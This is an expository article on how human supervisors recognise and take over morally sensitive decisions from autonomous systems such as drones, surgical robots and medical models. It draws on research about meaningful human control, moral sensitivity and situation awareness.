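# Human Takeover of Moral Decisions from Autonomous Systems

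## What the supervisor and the system must each be able to do

In human takeover of moral decisions, an autonomous system does the routine work by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches it and takes over when a morally sensitive decision comes up. A decision is morally sensitive if its effects on people's welfare, rights or values matter enough to call for moral deliberation. Researchers have considered such arrangements for drones, surgical robots, self-driving cars and hospital triage. The arrangement is appealing because the supervisor makes the moral judgments, so the system needs no sense of right and wrong. But the supervisor has to anticipate and understand morally sensitive decisions, and the system has to be able to stop.

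*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen et al., 2020) gives the example of a surveillance drone with three jobs. The drone searches an area for a person who behaves suspiciously or fits a description, profiles that person by classifying their appearance and movements, and warns them. It can search alone, but the supervisor makes the decisions about profiling and warning because a wrong choice can harm someone. Profiling somebody in an open space takes away some of their privacy, while not profiling them may put other people's safety at risk. The harm ranges from needless video footage or a shoplifter who gets away to a forceful warning to an innocent person or a terrorist attack that nobody stopped.

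The same researchers also consider a surgical robot. Surgeons steered the robots of 2020 throughout, so the example concerns a future robot that does parts of an operation by itself. During brain surgery, continuing might risk damage to the brain, while stopping would greatly shorten the patient's life. The surgeon should make that choice. When a vessel bleeds, it is harder to say who should decide, because somebody has to act at once. If handing the decision to the surgeon would take too long, the robot has to make it.

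### The "human moral decision maker" pattern

Van der Waa and colleagues describe this arrangement as a team design pattern called the "human moral decision maker". A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide and hand over work. In this one, the machine carries out the main task on its own while the supervisor follows the work and watches for morally significant decisions. When the supervisor sees one coming, they halt the machine, make the decision and let the machine continue. The supervisor must always initiate the takeover, because the machine cannot distinguish moral decisions from others and so cannot raise an alarm.

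*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a drone is surveying an area at low altitude, as planned, when civilians come into view. The supervisor notices them, weighs a thorough inspection against their privacy, and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher. Keeping it low is also a moral decision, even though the drone's flight does not change.

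The pattern has three requirements:

- The supervisor must predict morally sensitive decisions in time.
- The supervisor must understand their moral implications well enough.
- The machine must be able to halt and resume its work at any time.

The supervisor must be able to predict moral decisions, because if they recognise a profiling decision only once the drone is already profiling, privacy has already been lost. They must also understand the decisions. For example, a surgeon might move to remedy a complication that threatens a patient, but the remedy could lower the patient's quality of life so far that it goes against what the patient had decided beforehand. A surgeon who does not have that in mind will act on instinct and may never realise there was a decision to make. Halting seems easier for a drone, which can circle for a while, than for a robot with an instrument inside a patient's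 skull.

Van der Waa and colleagues list two advantages: the machine needs no moral competence, and the supervisor is responsible for every moral decision, made or missed. The second is an advantage to people who fear that nobody will answer for what machines do, but it places a heavy burden on the supervisor.

Both disadvantages also fall on the supervisor. The first is the wrong amount of mental work. Supervisors with too much lose track of the situation, and those with too little become distracted or drowsy, so in either case they miss decisions or make them late. The second is that the supervisor may become what Van Diggelen and colleagues call an ethical scapegoat. In their example, a car suddenly passes full control to its driver in a difficult spot on the highway. The driver is nominally in control but has neither the time nor the awareness to do anything useful.

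### Two kinds of watching

The supervisor in this pattern has two jobs that are easy to confuse. Task supervision means following how the work is going, including which streets the drone has covered, what it is tracking now, and what is happening on the ground. Moral supervision means watching for morally sensitive decisions. In the drone example, the supervisor checks what the drone is about to do and considers whether a human should make that decision.

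This pattern creates a heavy workload because the supervisor must both follow the search and watch for profiling. A supervisor absorbed in the search might know the position of every drone and still miss that one has begun to profile a teenager. Someone who watched only for profiling would notice this, but would have little basis for a decision without knowing what the teenager had been doing or what the drone had seen before. As the number of drones grows, van der Waa and colleagues expect supervisors to lose their understanding of the situation, and then to profile and warn too often or too seldom. Other patterns reduce the workload by having the machine explain the situation when the supervisor steps in, or by having it watch for moral decisions itself.

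### In, on and off the loop

People who write about automation usually describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", but they use the term loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to several lineages. In aviation, it meant a user who prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it meant a person who authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, it meant a person whose responses help train a model.

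*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the picture with a question about causes. The question is what happens if the human does nothing. If the process then yields no decision, the human is in the loop and works like a gate. If the process runs to its end anyway, but the human could have stopped or changed it, the human is on the loop and works like a switch. One design choice can separate the two positions. The human is in the loop if the machine waits for approval before acting, and on the loop if it acts unless the human objects within a set time. A human is off the loop when nobody can change the decision while the system is making it.

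The same driver can be in all these positions in one car. If the car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If the car picks its own route and the driver may overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver is off the loop for braking. Somebody may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, though, and Baum and Laux count such advance settings as a further form of control on the loop.

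By this test the drone's supervisor is on the loop, because the drone does not wait for anybody. People often call the arrangement "in the loop" anyway, partly because a supervisor who steps in becomes necessary for that one outcome. Baum and Laux accept that the human is in the loop for that outcome. Designers want the supervisor to be in the loop in this way for every morally sensitive decision, but they build a system with a human on the loop for all decisions. This design achieves their aim only if the supervisor notices every moral decision.

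*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of people "out of the loop", they mainly meant a loop of information. A supervisor with a working stop button can still be out of the loop in this sense if they don't know what is happening.

### Why a human should decide

The usual reason for these requirements is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports three objections to such weapons. The first is that robots of the near future will not be able to draw the distinctions the law of war requires, such as between fighters and civilians. The second is that giving a machine control over a human life is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine. The third is that after an unlawful killing there may be nobody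 who can fairly be held responsible. These objections are the basis for the demand that humans stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain responsible for them.

A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is, strictly speaking, in the loop but controls nothing important. Because a human's presence is not enough, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

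Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and would respond differently if those reasons changed. If a commander would call off an attack because there were children at the target, the system tracks that reason if it would detect children when they were there, would not report them when they were not, and would change its action accordingly. Good results so far do not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that identifies people by a description could make the same kind of mistake.

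Tracing means that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and bring about, and that other people may rightly hold them to account for it. The idea comes from everyday judgements. We blame a drunk driver for the earlier choice to drink, even though they may have been incapable of driving properly when they crashed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, mention that someone who supervises an automated vehicle without understanding traffic rules would fail this condition.

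Takeover is supposed to satisfy both conditions because the supervisor responds to moral reasons that the machine cannot respond to, and the act can be traced back to the supervisor. But there are other ways to satisfy them, since the relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) allow that a system can be under meaningful human control while machines alone act, provided that people experience control, for instance because they instructed the machines beforehand, and that the behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines. The supervisor adds knowledge of the case at hand. According to Van Diggelen and colleagues, people who decide on the spot have facts that people who decide in advance lack, but they may not have the time to think that deciding in advance allows.

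Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a difficulty for the whole account, which is that moral reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single action. Thoroughness and privacy may have no common measure, in which case there is no correct altitude for the drone. Kozlovski thinks this is a problem for tracing as well as tracking. If this does happen, the reason for wanting a human there would have to be that somebody ought to take responsibility for the choice, since the human could not get the altitude right either.

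The other common reason is that machines lack moral competence. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that machines have neither the evolutionary background nor the capacity to appreciate a decision's emotional meaning. Sparrow (2021) goes further, arguing in *Why machines cannot be moral* that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a flawed understanding of ethics. Sparrow et al. (2025) write in *The Testimony Gap* that most discussions of AI ethics treat it as "an article of faith" that machines cannot be moral agents.

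Language models give some reason to doubt this faith. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) took twelve short moral cases from the literature, collected answers from six models and from lay people, and had 590 judges compare the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of five skills, and each did better on at least one. But on twelve new cases that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts, which is most of what moral supervision involves. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, however, and current ones are far stronger.

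Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are much more optimistic. Earlier researchers had marked models' answers to moral dilemmas against lists of considerations written by philosophers, and the models had done poorly. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. The lists from three frontier models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. In a wider comparison, the points that only the models raised outnumbered those that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one. This is good evidence that models know what tends to matter morally, but weaker evidence that they would notice when a situation raises a moral question. Four small models scored 81.2 to 86.2 per cent, so the measure hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Every model also started from a text that somebody had already chosen as a dilemma,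 whereas nobody tells a drone's supervisor that a situation is one.

A paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, existing tests cannot establish competence. Some models have even given opposite answers to the same question when only the format changed, which is the same problem as in the wolf and husky example. May does not think current systems are morally competent but allows that future ones might be.

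If a machine came to weigh these cases better than a tired supervisor with a few seconds to spare, taking the decision away from it would make the decision worse. This is the case for letting machines decide, and May says many ordinary people already prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's. Better machine judgment would answer the objection that machines cannot draw the necessary distinctions, but not the objection of principle or the worry that nobody answers for the harm. People who care mainly about outcomes should give up human takeover once machines are reliably better at the decisions in question, but those who think a person must answer for a grave harm would still have a reason to keep it.

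### The decision that nobody notices

Van der Waa and colleagues write that when the supervisor misses a moral decision, the machine ends up making it implicitly. If the drone profiles a passer-by who matches its description, the passer-by loses privacy without anyone having weighed it against safety. The drone can also fly past someone who is about to attack another person, and give no warning, because the would-be attacker does not fit the description.

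Machines "make" such decisions to varying degrees. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, which only carries out what humans decided at launch, with an unmanned vessel programmed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. The vessel has some room to interpret its orders, but they see no sharp boundary between the two. A missed decision can fall anywhere in that range. A designer may have foreseen the situation and chosen the default carefully, or nobody may have thought about it.

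The default also makes it hard to tell when a supervisor has missed a moral decision. When a supervisor looks at a planned action, finds it acceptable and doesn't intervene, the machine does exactly what it would have done if the supervisor had been asleep. Baum and Laux argue that such watching still matters because the supervisor would have prevented a bad decision. But it doesn't change the individual outcome, and a log of the drone's actions looks the same in both cases. A month without takeovers may mean that no moral decisions came up, that the supervisor agreed with all of them, or that the supervisor missed them all. To find out which, someone would need a separate count of the morally sensitive decisions, which the supervisor was supposed to identify.

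## How a supervisor recognises a morally sensitive decision

People who supervise machines are used to looking for faults, such as a drone straying off its route or a motor overheating. Engineers can often build alarms for faults because a fault is a departure from what the designers specified. Many morally sensitive decisions involve no such departure. When a drone is about to film an innocent passer-by who matches the description it was given, no alarm sounds because its motors, camera and classifier are all working and it is following its instructions.

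In *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, Van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues apply the "human moral decision maker" pattern to a model that predicts whether patients have diabetes. The model's developer is the supervisor, whose task supervision consists of checking whether the predictions are accurate and whose moral supervision consists of checking whether they are accurate for everybody. A model that learned from few patients of some ethnic group may make poor predictions for that group.

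A model's overall accuracy can hide bias against a minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to the majority, and the model is right about 95 per cent of them but only 70 per cent of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 92.5 per cent. Van Stijn and colleagues note that correcting such a bias usually lowers average accuracy. If the correction brought the two groups to 90 and 85 per cent, overall accuracy would fall to 89.5 per cent. An alarm set to go off below 90 per cent would therefore go off for the fairer model but not for the biased one.

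The supervisor has to look at what the machine is about to do, and to whom. In the drone example, van der Waa and colleagues have supervisors follow the drones' intentions and the information the drones send back. An intention is the next planned action, such as switching from searching to profiling, and it is a valuable cue because it appears before the drone acts. But the intention alone is rarely enough. Profiling a person may be routine at the gate of a military base and a serious intrusion outside a clinic, and the supervisor needs the video to know which it is.

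Supervisors also need an early cue because, after recognising a decision, they still need time to deliberate and make it. Looking ahead is part of situation awareness, but a supervisor can foresee exactly what a drone will do and still not see that it matters morally.

### From noticing an event to judging it serious

Van der Waa and colleagues base their account of moral supervision partly on the work of the psychologist Robert Sternberg. Sternberg (2012), in *Teaching for Ethical Reasoning*, divides ethical behaviour into eight steps:

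1. Notice that something is happening that may call for a response.
2. See that it has an ethical side.
3. Judge that side serious enough to deal with.
4. Accept that dealing with it is one's own job.
5. Find an ethical rule that bears on it.
6. Work out what the rule requires in this case.
7. Prepare for the pressures against acting on it.
8. Act.

In Sternberg's example, a student named John sees another student, Bill, cheating in an exam. John may not register what he saw. He may register it but think only about whether Bill will get away with it, or think it wrong but petty, or leave it to the teacher. In each case, John stops before he has considered any ethical rule. Sternberg concludes that acting ethically is hard even for people with good principles, because missing one step is usually enough to stop them.

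The model draws on research into bystanders, who tend not to intervene if they think somebody else might. Sternberg mentions divinity students who were about to lecture on the Good Samaritan but were no more likely than other bystanders to help a person in distress. Similarly, a supervisor's knowledge of ethics doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't think of it while at the screen.

Moral supervision consists of the first three steps. The fourth should follow from the supervisor's job description, and the remaining steps are part of the takeover.

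The first step fails when a person sees an event as insignificant. In ASCD's *Ethics from thought to action*, Sternberg recalls telling leadership students about collecting a double reimbursement, which some of them may have seen as a nonevent. A drone's switch to profiling can also seem like a nonevent if it appears on the screen as just another status message.

At the second step, the supervisor may think of the event in terms that leave out the ethics. Sternberg, in *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning*, gives the example of a genocide that people dismiss as a civil war, often because the perpetrators have tried to make it look like one. The labels on a drone's display can have a similar effect unintentionally. "Track 14, match 0.87" refers to a person, but a supervisor who reads it is unlikely to consider what that person would object to.

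The third step depends on a standard of seriousness, which can slip. Sternberg calls this ethical drift and compares it to a boat that travels far at sea without visibly changing position. It happens under pressure, for example when resources are scarce or people see others cutting corners. Supervisors who watch their colleagues approve every profiling with little scrutiny could drift in the same way, judging by what was recently normal. Promoting experienced people to the job may not help, since Sternberg cites two studies in which leaders seemed less inclined to define situations in ethical terms as they rose in their companies.

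James Rest's older 1986 model has only four stages: recognising a moral issue, judging what is right, forming the intention to do it, and doing it. The first stage requires an ability that psychologists call moral sensitivity. Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues, in *Moral sensitivity in business*, define it as the ability to identify moral issues and ascribe importance to them, so it covers Sternberg's second and third steps. Sims and Bingham (2017), in *The Moderating Effect of Religiosity*, distinguish this ability from moral awareness, which results from using it. A supervisor can be very morally sensitive and still be unaware of the decision on the screen because they are paying attention to something else.

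According to Sims and Bingham, information attracts attention if it is vivid, salient or accessible. It is accessible if it fits a category the person has used often or recently. For someone who has spent three hours comparing jackets with a description, the category "match" is much more accessible than "patient" or "child". *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* raises a similar problem about companies, where business values may be more salient than moral ones.

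### The man outside the clinic

Some moral issues are easier to recognise than others. In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that moral issues differ in "moral intensity", which has six components. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) collects his definitions to apply them to car crashes, but the definitions also fit drones.

A drone searching for a bag thief in a grey hooded jacket might find a man in such a jacket outside an addiction clinic and plan to descend and film his face and gait.

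| Component | What it measures | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | The total harm or benefit to the people affected | Moderate: the footage could reveal his treatment and cost him his job |
| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is bad or good | Strong on medical privacy, weaker on filming in a street |
| Probability of effect | The chance that the act takes place and causes the predicted harm | The filming is almost certain, the loss of his job unlikely |
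| Temporal immediacy | How soon the consequences begin | He loses privacy in seconds, and perhaps his job in months |
| Proximity | How near the decision-maker feels to the people affected | Low: the supervisor sees a stranger from above |
| Concentration of effect | How few people bear a harm of a given size | High: it all falls on one man |

The probability of effect is the probability that the system takes an action multiplied by the probability that the action then has the effect. If a drone has a 0.95 probability of filming a man, and he would then have a 0.02 probability of losing his job because of the footage, the probability of that harm is 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019.

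To recognise this decision, the supervisor must notice that the drone is switching from searching to profiling. They must then see that the man may be a patient as well as a thief, and judge that exposing him would be serious enough to stop the drone. That takes the supervisor through Sternberg's first three steps but only Rest's first stage, because they have not yet decided whether to film him. They might film him now, or keep the drone high until he has walked away from the clinic. Jones thought that intensity affects every stage of a moral decision. For someone watching a screen, it matters most when they judge whether the issue is serious.

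The evidence for the six components is uneven. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, classified 125 empirical papers and found that only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association with ethical decision-making. The association was moderate for immediacy, concentration and probability, and weak for proximity. The order of importance is still open to doubt. Sims and Bingham cite a study that varied all six, in which probability, harm and time accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in moral intensity, leaving 25 per cent for the other three, including social consensus. The weak result for proximity is mildly encouraging for drone supervision, because the supervisors are always far away.

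These studies, however, measure which features of a case people react to, and those may not be the ones that matter morally. In the exploratory study *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians*, trainees more often picked out the right skills of ethical sensitivity, such as considering the perspectives of the people involved, when a written case was more intense. The diabetes model is a less intense case because it harms many patients a little over several years and its developer never sees them. In total it may do far more harm than one intrusive video. A supervisor who relies on an immediate reaction is more likely to notice the man outside the clinic than the misdiagnosed patients.

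### Whether a list could cover every case

A list of triggers would spare supervisors some of the work of recognising morally sensitive decisions. For a drone, the list might include children, medical buildings, places of worship and any use of force. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether such a list could ever be complete.

Barbara Herman, a Kantian, holds that people need rules before they can begin to deliberate. Kant's test asks whether everybody could act on the principle one is acting on, but it does not help someone who has overlooked the feature that makes the action questionable. In one of Herman's examples, a person kindly helps a stranger who is struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, without noticing that the stranger may be stealing art. Herman calls the rules that pick out such features "rules of moral salience". People learn these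 rules as part of their moral education. They mark the kinds of act that need a justification, but mostly do not settle what to do.

On Herman's view, it makes sense to write a trigger list to help drone supervisors recognise morally sensitive decisions, as a good upbringing helps people do in everyday life. The item "medical building" would prompt the supervisor to stop and think, which is enough to start a takeover, but it would not forbid filming.

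John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that what a virtuous person knows cannot be written down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, even to the person who wrote them. He compared virtue to perception, in that a virtuous person is sensitive to what each situation requires and can respond to new situations without a formula. If he is right, a list of morally sensitive situations cannot replace the supervisor's judgment. The situations missing from the list will tend to be those nobody imagined, which are a large part of the reason for having a human supervisor.

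Jonathan Dancy's particularism holds that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Similarly, a child's presence is usually a reason for a drone not to film, but it is a reason to film if the child is lost and the drone is looking for her.

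A feature that counts for an action in one case and against it in another is less of a problem for a list of triggers than for a list of principles. A trigger only has to mark cases that deserve a look, so it can include the presence of a child without settling which way that counts. But almost any feature might matter in some context. A grey jacket means nothing until the drone flies over a demonstration where grey jackets identify the members of a banned party. No list would include grey jackets, because the drone would then halt constantly.

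Van Stijn and colleagues describe a variant of their diabetes system that relies on preset conditions, such as diagnoses being over 10 per cent less accurate for people of one ethnic background. They see the clear boundaries as an advantage, but the risk of missing situations outside them as a disadvantage. This condition would not detect, for example, that the model served old people badly.

An incomplete list of sensitive decisions can still help. Suppose that a supervisor without a list spots 70 of every 100 sensitive decisions, and that a list would reliably cover 60 of the 100. If the supervisor still spotted 70 per cent of the other 40, the total would rise to 60 + 28 = 88. If the supervisor stopped looking for anything not on the list, the total would fall to 60, which is worse than having no list. In this example, the list helps as long as the supervisor spots more than 10 of the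 40 unlisted decisions.

### Learning to see

Supervisors have to notice for themselves the morally sensitive decisions that no list covers, and some philosophers think that people can train this ability. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a woman who finds her son's wife common and noisy. The woman suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and fresh. She behaved impeccably all along, so only her view of her daughter-in-law has changed. Murdoch thought that most of the work of choosing is done before the moment of choice, because people can choose only within the world they see.

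Lawrence Blum argues that moral perception consists of several abilities, and that a person may be better at some than others. In one of his examples, a white man is relieved when a taxi stops for him, and only afterwards realises that the driver passed a black woman and her child to reach him. The same man might be quick to notice that a stranger is in pain. If Blum is right, a supervisor who is good at spotting physical danger may need separate practice at spotting unfairness.

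Much of the research on such training comes from nursing. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 studies of nursing students, most of them in Turkey, Iran and China. Thirteen of the 16 courses that used participatory methods, such as role play and simulated cases, significantly improved students' sensitivity, as did three of the five that relied mainly on lectures. Shi and colleagues conclude that participation works better, but with so few lecture courses the difference could easily be due to chance. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In Iran, role play was more effective than lectures and the advantage remained two months later, while in Korea debates did no better than lectures.

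Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that fits Blum's view. Students whose practice cases all concerned a single patient often failed to see the ethical side of sharing out medical resources, and some didn't consider an unfair distribution an ethical issue. A drone supervisor who had practised only on privacy cases might similarly fail to notice other kinds of ethical issues.

Training can greatly increase moral sensitivity at first. Zia, Sabeghi and Mahmoudirad (2023), in *Problem-based learning versus reflective practice on nursing students' moral sensitivity*, randomly assigned 74 students to three groups. Two groups spent four two-hour sessions on professional ethics and moral dilemmas, one solving the dilemmas in set steps and the other reflecting on them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the problem-solving group rose from 55 to 86 and the reflective group from 54 to 82, while the control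 group stayed at about 55. Three months later the two trained groups had slipped to 82 and 73, so supervisors would probably need refresher courses. Choe, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Ethics Seminar on Moral Sensitivity and Ethical Behavior*, found no significant rise among nurses who attended a monthly seminar for six months, but that group had only 17 nurses, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

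It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to a control room. Zia and colleagues' trial measured students' sensitivity by how far they agreed with 25 statements, and the trained groups answered just after a course on the same subject. Schmocker and colleagues wrote that the field lacked satisfactory measures, and tested a revised one. One difficulty is that people who know they are taking an ethics test will look for ethical issues. Sims and Bingham tried to avoid this by presenting their questionnaire as a survey of social issues. It began with general questions about values and activities outside work, and the first of its five scenarios was a harmless one about courtesy in a grocery queue. A fair test of supervisors would hide a few morally sensitive decisions in hours of ordinary drone footage and count how many led to a takeover.

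### When supervisors disagree

Two attentive supervisors may still disagree about the man outside the clinic. Rhim and colleagues stress that people respond to an issue as they perceive it, and one person may find it more intense than another does. They propose that idealists, who think harm to others is always avoidable, will perceive more intensity than relativists, who doubt universal rules. They also cite a review of 139 studies with 30,230 participants in 29 countries, which found that both attitudes vary between cultures in predictable ways. Supervisors from different backgrounds may therefore disagree about which decisions are morally sensitive, however well they are trained.

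Agreement among supervisors is only weak evidence that they are right. *Fear of Missing Out's (FoMO) relationship with moral judgment and behavior* reports an argument by Butterfield and colleagues that social context most influences whether people identify a moral issue. In a control room where everyone treats profiling as routine, a newcomer will probably learn to do the same. Social consensus is also one of Jones's components of moral intensity, so disputed issues are less intense and easier to overlook, although they most need deliberation.

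When two supervisors watch the same drones, someone must decide whether one objection is enough to halt them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned actions are morally sensitive. Each supervisor spots 70 per cent of those, wrongly objects to 10 per cent of the rest, and errs independently of the other.

| Rule | Sensitive decisions caught, of 10 | Needless halts, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor alone | 7 | 99 |
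| Halt if either objects | 9.1 | 188 |
| Halt only if both object | 4.9 | 10 |

Halting whenever one supervisor objects suits a drone that can circle while the supervisors talk, but it suits surgery much less well because every needless halt prolongs the operation. The figures also overstate the benefit of a second supervisor, because two people with the same training and the same screen tend to miss the same things, and each may leave the watching to the other, as Sternberg's bystanders did.

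One argument for acting on a single objection does not depend on these numbers. When two competent people disagree about whether a decision calls for moral deliberation, they already have something to deliberate about. But this would also allow one very cautious supervisor to stop everything.

Often only one supervisor is on duty, so disagreement between supervisors appears as inconsistency between shifts. For example, the drone films a man outside the clinic on Monday and leaves another alone on Tuesday. If supervisors reviewed recorded flights together, they would notice such differences and could add the cases they agreed on to their list of triggers. They could also count the sensitive decisions, which is necessary for working out how many a supervisor missed. But where the reviewers disagree, they cannot say whether the supervisor missed a decision or rightly let it pass.

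## Situation awareness and the time a takeover needs

A supervisor can judge a planned action only if they know what the system is doing and why, and building that knowledge takes time. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call this knowledge situation awareness. In the best-known model, the engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

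Suppose a supervisor is watching four drones search a town for a thief. Perception is seeing that the third drone has stopped over the market and that its status has changed from "searching" to "tracking". Comprehension is realising that the drone has found a teenager, standing with friends, who fits the thief's description. Projection is foreseeing that in about half a minute the drone will descend and film the teenager's face.

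A person can have the lower levels without the higher ones. Some supervisors could read out the status of every drone correctly and not know why one has stopped. Takeover depends most on projection, since the supervisor has to step in before the drone descends.

### Measuring awareness by stopping the task

The usual way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about what was going on. The simulator has a record of the true answers, so the experimenter can score the replies and then let the task continue. For the drone supervisor, the questions might be:

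- Perception: which drones are tracking a person?
- Comprehension: why did the third drone stop?
- Projection: which drone will start profiling next?

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, summarise the criticisms of SAGAT. It measures awareness at a few moments rather than continuously, and it relies heavily on memory. In one driving experiment, people forgot where some cars had been while they were reporting the others. Other researchers have tried asking questions during the task or using physiological measures. Lu and colleagues still consider SAGAT the most widely applied and best validated method, since several studies have found that people with higher scores also do the task better.

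Moral supervision is harder to score this way. The simulator records which drone was tracking a person, but not whether the tracking called for moral deliberation. Asking participants about ethics would also prompt them to look for ethical issues until the next freeze. A safer approach would be to ask what a drone is about to do and whom it will affect, and to see whether the participant mentions the teenager.

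### Whether the concept is circular

After an accident, investigators often write that the operator had lost situation awareness. If their only evidence is that the operator did the wrong thing, the explanation is circular, because they infer the loss of awareness from the error it is supposed to explain. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that awareness could end up as the cause of itself in this way. Flach accepted the term as a description of something worth studying, but called it "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when people use it as a causal explanation.

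Endsley replied to critics of the model twenty years later in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), arguing that their objections rested on misreadings of it. The best defence against the charge of circularity is that SAGAT measures awareness separately from performance. If participants who score badly at a freeze respond slowly to a failure ten minutes later, low awareness is not just another name for the slow response.

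That defence works for experiments, where situation awareness has been measured, but it doesn't help an investigator who has only the accident. A low score also doesn't show why the supervisor knew so little, which might be because of the display, the number of drones or a poor briefing. In a later commentary on Endsley's model, Flach prefers to treat mind and situation as a single system, in which the mind is a means of adapting to what the situation demands. On either view, an inquiry into a missed moral decision should start with "the supervisor lost situation awareness" and go on to ask why, because stopping there only blames the supervisor in technical language.

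### Out of the loop

People who hand a task to a machine tend to know less about it and respond more slowly when the machine fails, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four signs of it: people overlook changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the system's state, and lose the manual skills they would need to take over.

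In one case, a Boeing 747 nearly crashed into the Pacific. An engine was gradually failing, but the pilots did not notice because the autopilot compensated with the rudder. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, at Detroit in 1987, an airliner's crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off. They relied on an automatic warning, which did not sound, and only one person on board survived.

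Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the problem in a navigation experiment. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, took over varying amounts of the work and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was the change from active to passive processing. Passive processors, as drone supervisors are for most of a shift, read the same displays as active ones, but only to agree or disagree with the machine's choice. They do not plan, choose or carry out anything themselves, so they have less reason to work out how the information fits together.

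If passivity is the cause, leaving people some of the work should help. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre, and there were always too many to eliminate. The ten divisions differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, devised strategies, selected one and carried it out.

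Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times to ask SAGAT questions. Five of the ten divisions show the pattern of results:

| Division of work | Devises strategies | Selects one | Carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes reached the centre |
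| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many more boxes dealt with than by hand, but slow recovery after a failure |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed and good understanding, but slow recovery |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Good understanding; the person still helps to monitor |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Good understanding; the computer also monitors |

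In the fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) mainly conclude that people benefit most when the computer carries out their choices, but only while the automation works. When it fails, people who have stopped carrying out the task themselves recover worse. Having a person and a computer devise strategies together was worse than leaving this to either alone.

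The students better understood which boxes mattered and which were finished when the computer made the selection, even under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, since selecting took time that the students could otherwise spend looking at the boxes. Under automated decision making, however, students understood the task well but still recovered slowly, apparently because queuing up future work had drawn their attention away from the present.

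These trials lasted ten minutes and kept everybody busy, while a drone supervisor may watch for hours with little to do. Passivity is probably more harmful there. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reviews the idea that a medium degree of automation keeps people in the loop and finds the evidence mixed. So it is uncertain whether letting drone supervisors choose which street to search next would improve their moral supervision. They would know the search better, but they would have less attention left for the people in the street.

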